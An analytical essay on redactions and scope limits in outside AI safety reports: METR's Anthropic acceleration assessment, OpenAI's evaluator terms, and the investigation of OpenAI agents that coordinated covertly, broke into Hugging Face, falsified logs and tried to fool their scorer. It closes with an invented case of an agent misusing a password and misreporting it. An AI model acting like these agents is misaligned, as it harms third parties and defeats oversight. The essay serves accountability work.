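Two people who read only the public version identified some of the largest gaps. One was Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The other was Mowshowitz, in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Their accounts suggest roughly this division:

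| Question | What the public can read | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | An analysis of test scores | A wide range of other evidence of acceleration |
| How much of this is due to AI? | METR's estimate, and its finding that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation | METR's reasons for thinking AI is now responsible for most of it |
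| Could progress speed up further? | METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent this | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The test scores, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leave a lot of room for doubt. The index combines results from many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From the published evidence alone, a reader could believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its pace. METR's belief that the pace roughly doubled rests partly on material that the reader can't see.

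Outsiders can test the estimate in some ways. Cotra started from METR's conclusion that overall progress had doubled. Improved methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double it. If computing power for experiments matters about as much as researchers' labor, the labor speedup would have to be the square of that, making researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raised this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is encouraging, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on several rough assumptions. The calculation also can't confirm that progress doubled, because it assumes that it did.

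Even full access to the evidence might not settle what it means. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain what to make of it, and the METR team wasn't unanimous. When evidence is this ambiguous, readers of a redacted report have to accept the evaluator's judgment as well as its facts.

News reports then condensed the assessment further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried a one-sentence description saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The sentence omitted the word "likely", the range and the mention of well-specified tasks. METR's public text contained all three, so Anthropic's redactions didn't cause the omissions.

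### How much readers have to trust METR

Six weeks earlier, Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) had argued for a different approach. She wrote that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust them to judge difficult scientific questions correctly. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can form their own views and learn which evaluators are good. If they publish only their verdicts, companies can more easily choose friendly evaluators. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had come fairly close to this ideal. The November assessment falls well short of it. According to Brinsa, METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

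Some people don't think METR deserves that much trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it isn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

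METR's published work partly answers the charge that it is too friendly. METR told the public that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the company might have crossed its own threshold in July, and it put the extent of the November redactions at the top of the page. But METR still lacks a bank supervisor's authority. Anthropic can stop inviting METR, while a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave, and METR has admitted that concern for such relationships affects which redactions it contests.

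Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also endorsed another writer's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the UK committee's request

Anthropic had explained its general policy on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. For the November assessment, it gave the narrower reason that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder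 who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on social media that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This reason is plausible, since evidence about what is making one company faster would probably help others copy it, and Amodei had been calling on the whole industry to slow down. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

Even the direction in which the redactions slant the report is hard to guess. The usual models of disclosure assume that a company hides whatever makes it look worse. But rapid acceleration can appeal to investors while worrying regulators, and Anthropic was dealing with both that autumn. Cotra points out that in its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A reader who wanted to assume the worst about every redaction would first have to decide whether that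 meant the worst for an investor or for a regulator.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave Anthropic until December 4 to supply the complete METR safety report or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

On the day of the deadline, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could provide neither the unredacted report nor the omitted information. White gave one reason for all the redactions, the same one Anthropic had given METR. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White described this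 as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The concession is honest, but White's reason only justifies not publishing the evidence, where competitors could read it, and doesn't justify refusing to share it confidentially. Byrne (2026) made this point in a reply the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that the case against publishing the material "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee whose job is to scrutinize AI developers. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

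Anthropic could reasonably worry that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that other legislatures would ask for the same access. But METR's staff had already read the material in confidence, so the company evidently trusts outsiders to keep its secrets under some conditions. A committee would also need expert help, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers had trouble interpreting the evidence. Still, Byrne's committee, unlike METR, would have a public duty to ask questions that doesn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

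### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including problems that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

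Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, has published the clearest account of its terms. It will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It plans two public reports, both listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

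The second of these explanations goes further than METR's statement in May, which covered only whether missing information was important to METR's own conclusions. Apollo can now point out that an evaluator who has seen the evidence may be certain of a finding that readers who haven't seen it have almost no reason to believe. The rule against suppressing unfavorable findings is harder to enforce, because most unfavorable findings about training will involve something confidential, which OpenAI can give as its reason for withholding them.

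Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors and OpenAI from careless remarks. But if an engineer privately described a serious failure that left no trace in the records, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said.

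Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that others criticized the limits on access. He himself was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable investigations, and he found plausible its claim to be keeping a pledge it made in a White House accord on AI. But assessors who get access to selected resources, depending on the evaluation, don't have the access of an employee. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise in its announcement, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

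## The redacted investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Early in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, or "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but on July 8 some of them began leaving notes for each other on a server that supplied them with software. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this message board over the next few days, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that between July 11 and July 13 its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI found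 evidence on July 20 that its agents were involved and told the public the next day.

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation. The investigation is a sanitized summary, because OpenAI owned the full record and could remove non-public details from what the investigators wrote. METR describes its process in unusual detail, so an outsider can trace where information about the agents' actions was lost before it reached the public.

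### From the agents' logs to the public

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They worked from two things OpenAI gave them: a copy of the message board, containing over 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts. OpenAI added more transcripts during the first visit and again for the third.

| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
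| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Unclear, so METR's first draft drew no confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | A minority of the activity (roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate) |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board |

METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, it could find the author of only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. On the third, it found the author of nearly all of the 100 messages it tried.

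Stating in a draft report what its data might have missed seems to have helped METR get better data. On August 3, METR asked for a broader set but offered to proceed without it if the report said what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take much longer. METR's next draft warned that the investigation might have missed important events. After reading it, OpenAI gathered the larger set and invited the investigators back. On that last visit, METR learned that some transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, so even the full record was imperfect.

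Three people could read very little of this in six days. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, drew attention to the roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits they spent on having AI agents read it for them. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. (An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was behind the rest.)

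In one example from METR, an agent in the attack submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, which METR considered substantially misleading. A second analysis agent that reviewed the case for METR suggested that the write-up might have been too harsh. METR caught the misleading write-up, but worried that other anecdotes in its report were too charitable to the agents for the same reason. It also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in some of its analysis, though METR noticed no specific case.

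Lifting every redaction would not restore what the analysis agents left out. The report also leaves out material for lack of time. METR ran twelve searches for particular behaviors across all the transcripts but couldn't read and use much of the latest results from three of them. The investigators added some anecdotes after leaving the building, when they could no longer check the transcripts.

OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty raw excerpts of reasoning, so they had to paraphrase or drop the others. They left out one passage because it wasn't among the thirty and they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

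The paraphrases may also have changed the agents' pronouns in a way that matters. The paraphrases mostly use "I", but in the raw excerpts agents nearly always write "we", even when they seem to be planning alone, as in "Our own utility maybe already near zero" or "We should obey collective." Using "I" makes the text easier to read, but the investigators were asking, among other things, how far the agents acted as a group, and a reader might take the pronoun as a clue. Because the originals of the paraphrased passages are secret, outside readers can't tell how many of them used "we".

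More information was lost after publication, for reasons other than OpenAI's redactions. METR and Redwood wrote in a short summary on social media that "we analyzed agents' reasons for joining the attack". In the full report, they explain that AI agents did this analysis and that METR and Redwood had no time to inspect it carefully. The summary's text states the limits on scope but mentions neither the unreliable AI analysis nor OpenAI's right to redact. A day after publication, Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the agents had attacked Hugging Face "to obtain the answers", although METR had concluded that this was not the main reason.

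### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of material was missing.

At the top of its report, METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else "important to our conclusions" except where the text says so. METR had used the same kind of redaction summary statement in its report on four AI companies. Like the earlier one, this statement leaves room for unmarked cuts that METR thought unimportant. It also covers only redactions. METR edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to other feedback from OpenAI, and it doesn't list these edits. Most were probably harmless, but moving a finding from the first page to the fortieth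 can change what readers conclude.

Many of the marked redactions concern numbers. METR replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]" to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. In a chart of how often the agents' working environments reset themselves, METR may have rounded the counts "in some way that we are intentionally not describing". It calculated that these resets had erased 7.5% of the relevant activity, but settled on an estimate of 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for lowering the figure, so readers cannot check the correction, though neither figure would change METR's account of the attack much.

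The missing total number of agents could matter more. METR says only that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands, and notes that OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail. The share of agents that used the message board would be 6% if there were 20,000 agents, but only about 1% if there were 100,000. Someone estimating how likely this is to happen again would want to know which. OpenAI partly makes up for the omission with a chart showing how participation varied with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed, but METR's account doesn't include that chart.

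Besides its right to redact, OpenAI had influence over the report because METR wanted to keep good relationships with AI companies, a concern it also had in its May report. During the investigation, the authors were "consciously aware" that they might make companies less willing to invite outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

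METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because most readers would never have found out otherwise. But METR doesn't say which judgment calls it means, so a reader can't tell whether it softened an adjective or dropped a finding. OpenAI also gave feedback on August 2 and August 12, then returned redactions and edits to near-final versions on August 20 and August 24. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, even though OpenAI had drawn on METR's work in writing it.

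### What the scope left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how the agents reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the nature of the test contributed to their behavior

OpenAI asked for the last one. The others resemble questions in a proposal that METR published on July 28, the day before the agreement. The Decoder describes that proposal as a structured process in which AI companies would log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

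The agreement left out three other topics that METR had proposed: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior and what might fix it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's own investigation and remedies.

OpenAI says it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the software server that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This period is sensible for studying one attack, but it leaves out the message boards of May and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* pointed out that agents read 956 stored secrets in that break-in.

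The list of questions probably kept more from readers than the dates did. For example, OpenAI says that on June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. This happened within the agreed dates, eleven days before the agents set up the board they used to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI's response to the incident was outside the scope, and METR's chronology skips from June 26 to July 4, when the agents' activity knocked the server offline. Someone who read only METR's report would think that the outage first alerted the company's security staff.

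METR asked about the gap in its records for that period, and OpenAI assured METR that it was not missing any "critical steps related to the incident." That may be true if "the incident" means the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI wiped the old message board on July 6 and the agents had to start a new one. But a regulator asking whether the company could have prevented the attack would probably consider the June 27 alert the most important event of the month.

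For anyone assessing OpenAI, the scope of METR's report seems to have been a greater limit than any of its redactions. The marked redactions mostly hid quantities, while the scope excluded what people at OpenAI knew and when. A researcher who wants to judge whether the agents meant to deceive anyone may have lost more to the limit on raw reasoning.

Redactions and limits on scope also leave readers with different kinds of doubt. Someone outside OpenAI had read each redacted figure and could say whether it mattered, but METR had no basis for commenting on subjects that were out of scope. The redaction summary statement could be accurate and still mislead a reader who skipped the pages on scope into thinking the investigation was complete. METR could reduce that risk by adding a sentence beside the statement: "We did not examine whether OpenAI could have prevented this attack."

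### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI disclosed some of what it had kept out of METR's scope. Its own report covers the May incidents, the June alert, the July 19 break-in and the response, including some unflattering details. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the boards even after the July outage. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for breaking out of bounds, and that such behavior had increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model. It wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

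The scope therefore left these subjects without a published outside check. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI's report doesn't set out CrowdStrike's conclusions separately. Some of the claims that METR didn't test are reassuring, and they may well be right. OpenAI says that its models are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

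Where the two reports overlap, they can be compared:

| Question | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it | To find solutions to their tasks |
| Did tampering affect the record? | Yes, in about 7% of transcripts, on a small scale | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |
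| Did agents try to deceive people? | Rarely, though the searches could have missed serious cases | There was little evidence of it |
| How many tasks were impossible? | 30–40%, by the test authors' estimate | No model has ever solved 22% |

The most important disagreement is about motive. METR found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI ran no such check. In an interview with Forlini, the investigators said that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained the flag legitimately.

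Breaking into another company to learn how to fool whoever checks an agent's work is closer to attacking oversight than to cheating on a test. A safety team might respond to it quite differently than to an agent stealing answers. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in its report that agents tried to trick the automated graders, but it describes the attack on Hugging Face as a search for solutions.

METR has the better evidence, because the agents' early success with the flags doesn't depend on how their motives are interpreted. Its classification of motives is weaker and more mixed. METR had an AI agent examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was getting information about the scorer for around 60 agents, and finding solutions or records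 for roughly 30, though METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's explanation, the milder of the two explanations, is therefore incomplete rather than false.

Both statements about tampering could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different logs from the ones it gave METR. Neither report says whether they do. If the investigators had seen OpenAI's sentence before publication, they might have asked. Exchanging drafts would have taken OpenAI little effort and would have let readers know whether the logs the companies' monitors read are reliable.

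The reports broadly agree about the deception of people, but OpenAI's version is shorter and sounds firmer. METR warned that its searches couldn't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. A reader who saw only OpenAI's sentence would be more confident in the finding than the investigators were.

Readers of both reports still can't see the exact instructions the agents received. METR provided a paraphrase, in which the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI didn't reply when Forlini asked about the same gap in its own report. The wording affects how much blame belongs to the agents and how much to the people who set the task.

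### The case for an investigator with legal powers

Jackson and Ford found the details of the incident scary but the limits of the investigation "terrifying". In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) focused on the shortage of people and time. He saw the episode as a real test of the idea that friendly AI can keep dangerous AI in check, and thought the idea had fallen short.

In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena objected that the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body with expert staff and the authority to compel documents and testimony, which could partner with groups such as METR. Their model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes and has subpoena powers. MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate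 OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders had also asked the administration for an independent investigation.

Several official inquiries have started since. In September, *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley was opening one, on the grounds that Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on". *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida individually were also looking into the incident.

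Nguyen and colleagues worry that these inquiries could go wrong by adopting the language of "rogue" agents. They argue that an inquiry focused on the models' behavior can end up helping the company defend itself, because it draws attention away from how managers designed and ran the test. The same objection applies to the seven questions. Nearly all of them are about the agents, and the one OpenAI added directs attention to a test that other people wrote. None of them is about who decided to restart the experiments on July 7, two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over its software server.

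The investigators have a good answer to some of this. They took no payment. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, raised the limits on how fast they could use its models, and let them question nine researchers at some length. It also invited them back twice, though it could have held them to the original two days. They said that without AI help, the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it was, compared with leaving the investigation to the company alone. The report came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, when disputes over documents would still have been holding up most compulsory inquiries.

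OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles incidents in training and testing, and that a safety committee of its foundation's board provides independent oversight. This doesn't really answer Arnold and Llerena, who complain that every outside check so far has depended on the company's permission.

Subpoena powers would deal with the problem of scope most directly. An investigator who didn't need OpenAI's agreement could have asked about June 27 without worrying that a harsh finding would keep it from being invited back. A federal body would still have needed AI to read most of the millions of tokens, though it could have insisted on more time and on a model that had played no part in the attack. It would also still have had to redact its published report, because the details of the break-in are dangerous to publish.

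An investigator with legal powers might also be able to run experiments that METR couldn't. METR had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model behaves when, for example, its task is possible or its instructions mention other companies' systems. OpenAI says it has moved the model into restricted storage, so an investigator may still be able to run those experiments.

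## A procedure for writing and checking an oversight summary

Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for summarizing an AI agent's run for people who can't see the record. Most of the steps can be found separately in intelligence directives, court rulings and METR's reports. An invented case is the easiest way to see how they fit together.

### One run, two summaries

Suppose a company called Tallow Systems runs coding agents for other businesses. After one run goes wrong, its investigators write this internal account:

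> On May 12, an engineer asked an agent to repair the invoice export for Quillmere Dental, a chain of clinics. The agent had a password only for a test database, and the test data did not reproduce the fault. It found an administrator's password for Quillmere's live database by using a flaw in the Pellam file server that lets any account open other accounts' backups. It stayed logged in for 90 minutes and read the invoices of 340 patients, which list their treatments. Before logging in, the agent wrote in its reasoning, "This password isn't for us, but the test data is useless." In its final report it wrote, "The backup included a password, so I took access to be approved." The database's log, which is on a separate machine that the password does not open, shows that the agent changed nothing. The agent probably did not send the invoices outside the company, but we have low confidence in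 this because network logs are missing for 25 of the 90 minutes. Two of us think the agent likely knew it lacked permission. The third thinks the chances are roughly even, because "us" could mean the export program. We have changed the password. Pellam's maker has not fixed the flaw, which also exposes other customers' backups, including one with payment card numbers. We examined only this run.

Tallow can't publish this, because it names a customer and describes a flaw that attackers could still use. But a state regulator has to decide whether to ask Tallow to suspend its agents' access to live customer data, and will rely on the published summary. A hurried editor might write:

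> While repairing a billing export, a coding agent accessed a customer's live database with a password stored on a company server. It made no changes, and the available network logs show no sign that data left the company. The agent reported that it had thought the access was approved. The company has since changed the password.

Every sentence is true, but the regulator would probably conclude that the agent had misunderstood its permissions and that the problem was over. The editor left out how the agent got the password, the gap in the logs, the agent's earlier explanation and the fact that the flaw is still open. Tallow could have mentioned all four without giving away anything dangerous. A sound summary would be longer:

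> In May, an engineer asked a coding agent to repair a billing export for a health-care provider. The agent exploited a flaw in another company's software to find an administrator's password that nobody had given it. It used the password to log in to the provider's live database and read several hundred patients' invoices, which list their treatments. A log that the agent could not reach shows that it changed nothing.
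>
> We assess that the agent probably did not send the invoices outside the company. We have low confidence in this judgment because over a quarter of the network logs for that period are missing.
>
> The agent gave two conflicting explanations. Before logging in, it wrote that the password wasn't "for us". Afterward, it reported that it had taken access to be approved. Two of the three investigators think it likely knew that it lacked permission. The third thinks the chances are roughly even, because "us" could mean the export program.
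>
> We have changed the password, but the software's maker has not fixed the flaw. We examined only this run. We did not check whether other agents had used the flaw or whether our monitoring should have caught this one sooner.
>
> We left out:
>
> - the provider's name, to protect its patients (no effect on our conclusions)
> - the software's name and how the flaw works, because attackers could use them (no effect on our conclusions)
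> - what else the flaw exposes, because this would show attackers where to look (it would make the flaw look more serious)

### The drafting steps

An editor can get from the internal account to the second summary in seven steps:

1. List the conclusions and the evidence for each.
2. Mark what is sensitive, and why.
3. Replace sensitive details with broader terms, and delete only what no broader term can protect.
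4. Keep the confidence language and any dissent.
5. Note every omission, with its reason and the direction in which it would move the reader.
6. State the scope, including obvious questions that nobody examined.
7. Correct the summary if the conclusions change, and tell everyone who received it.

For the first two steps, Tallow's editor might draw up a table:

| Conclusion | Evidence | Who or what wrote the record | Sensitive part |
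|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used a password it hadn't been given | Its instructions and the login record | The engineer and the database | The customer's name |
| It changed nothing | The database log | The database | None |
| It probably sent nothing outside | Network logs, with a gap | The company's network equipment | None |
| It likely knew it lacked permission (one dissent) | Its reasoning and final report | The agent | The full text of its reasoning |
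| The flaw is still open | A test by Tallow's security staff | Tallow | The software's name and how the flaw works |

The third column matters because an agent's log can be wrong about what the agent was allowed to do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. An editor who had only the agent's log would report that the email was approved.

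Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it names the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. Checking the claim also requires a rule for reaching a verdict. If a required record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record. "The agent sent nothing outside the company" would be undecidable for Tallow. The investigators can still estimate how likely the claim is to be true, but the summary must mention the gap in the logs.

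*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor et al., 2024) offers a useful method for the third step. Its software uses a language model to generate several broader terms for a sensitive phrase, then ranks them by how general they are. The model tries to guess the original phrase from each replacement and the surrounding text, and the software keeps the most informative term for which this guess fails. On a benchmark of documents containing personal information, this method preserved more of the content than deleting the phrases did and raised the risk of identifying someone by less than one percentage point.

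Tallow's editor could replace "Quillmere Dental" with "a dental chain", "a health-care provider" or "a customer". "A customer" is the safest, but it hides that the agent read medical information, which could change the regulator's decision. "A dental chain" might make Quillmere too easy to identify if Tallow has only one such client. The editor should test the whole summary the same way, because details that are harmless on their own can identify someone in combination. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) found that a commercial tool removed direct identifiers from medical text but left histories and test results that an attacker could use to identify the patients.

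The editor kept two words of the agent's reasoning, "for us", because the investigators disagree about what the words mean. A paraphrase such as "the agent noted that the password was not intended for it" would have presented the majority's reading as fact. Two words are also unlikely to reveal much about the model's training.

The least familiar part of the procedure is noting the direction of each omission, meaning how the hidden material would change a reader's view of the flaw. A regulator who knows that the material would make the flaw look more serious can allow for that or ask to see it in confidence. But Tallow would rather write "no effect", so someone else who has read the full record should confirm each note.

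The last step needs a deadline, which Directive 209 doesn't set for correcting tearlines. If the missing network logs turned up and showed that the invoices had left the company, Tallow might have three days to notify every recipient. It should put the change at the top of the new version and keep the old one available, so that people who acted on it can see what was wrong.

### Testing the summary on readers

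Even a careful editor can't be sure what readers who haven't seen the full record will conclude from a summary. The most direct check is to give one group the full record and another the summary, ask both the same questions, and compare their answers. The regulator should help write the questions before anyone drafts the summary, so that they are relevant to its decision and the editor can't choose easy ones.

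Suppose Tallow recruits 120 people and randomly assigns 40 to the full record and 40 to each summary. These results are invented:

| Answer | Full record | Misleading summary | Sound summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallow should suspend access for now | 32 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| The agent likely knew it lacked permission | 27 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Patients' data may have left the company | 35 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
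| The security problem is not fully fixed | 38 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The misleading summary reduced support for suspension from 80% to 35%. This drop of 45 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26 to 64, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The editor can use the other answers to find the cause. For example, most readers of the misleading summary thought the security problem was over, so the sentence about the new password needs to mention the flaw.

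The sound summary reduced support by only 5 points, but the interval for that reduction runs from about −13 to 23 points. Tallow couldn't claim that the summary preserved the decision, because a test of this size could easily miss a shift of 15 points.

The number of readers needed depends mainly on the size of the difference that Tallow wants to detect. If a share p₁ of people with the full record would suspend access, and a share p₂ of people with the summary would, each group needs about

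n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

readers. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p₁ is 80%:

| Support among readers of the summary | Difference | Readers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 points | About 20 |
| 50% | 30 points | About 36 |
| 60% | 20 points | About 79 |
| 70% | 10 points | About 290 |
| 75% | 5 points | About 1,090 |

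Showing that a summary is good enough requires a different test from detecting a bad one. Tallow would have to choose the largest shift in readers' decisions it could accept, then show that the true shift is smaller. With a limit of 10 points, it would need about 275 readers in each group, even if the summary had no effect on the decision. A company can't show a dangerous record to 275 people, so tests this large are realistic only for old or harmless records.

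A small sample can establish very little. On its second visit, METR traced 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced 6 of the same 15. It then tried around 300 messages and traced 25%, which narrows the range to about 20% to 30%.

A small panel can still catch common misreadings. If 30% of readers would wrongly conclude that the flaw was fixed, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten readers will. If only 10% would, the chance falls to 65%. Tallow could therefore have a few people with access to the full record agree on the correct answers, then show the summary to ten others and discuss every wrong answer. This would help the editor fix the summary, but it wouldn't measure how often the summary misleads people.

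Both versions of the test are weaker when the record is very long. The full-record group could not read a thousand transcripts, so it would have to rely on the investigators' evidence and on log searches, and would probably share the investigators' blind spots.

### Different versions, an outside reader and the originals

The regulator, the public and the dental chain have different decisions to make, so one summary may not suit them all. Tallow could prepare several versions:

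| Reader | Decision | What they get beyond the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quillmere Dental | Which patients to notify | Its own name, the times and the affected invoices |
| Other exposed customers | Whether to move their backups | A private warning that names the software |
| The regulator | Whether to ask Tallow to suspend access | The software's name, what else the flaw exposes and the agent's reasoning |
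| An outside reviewer | Whether the other versions are fair | Everything |

All versions of the summary should give the same conclusions with the same confidence, and differ only in detail. Otherwise, Tallow could reassure the public while warning the regulator. Each additional version also increases the chance of a leak, and someone who obtains two versions can compare them to work out what is missing.

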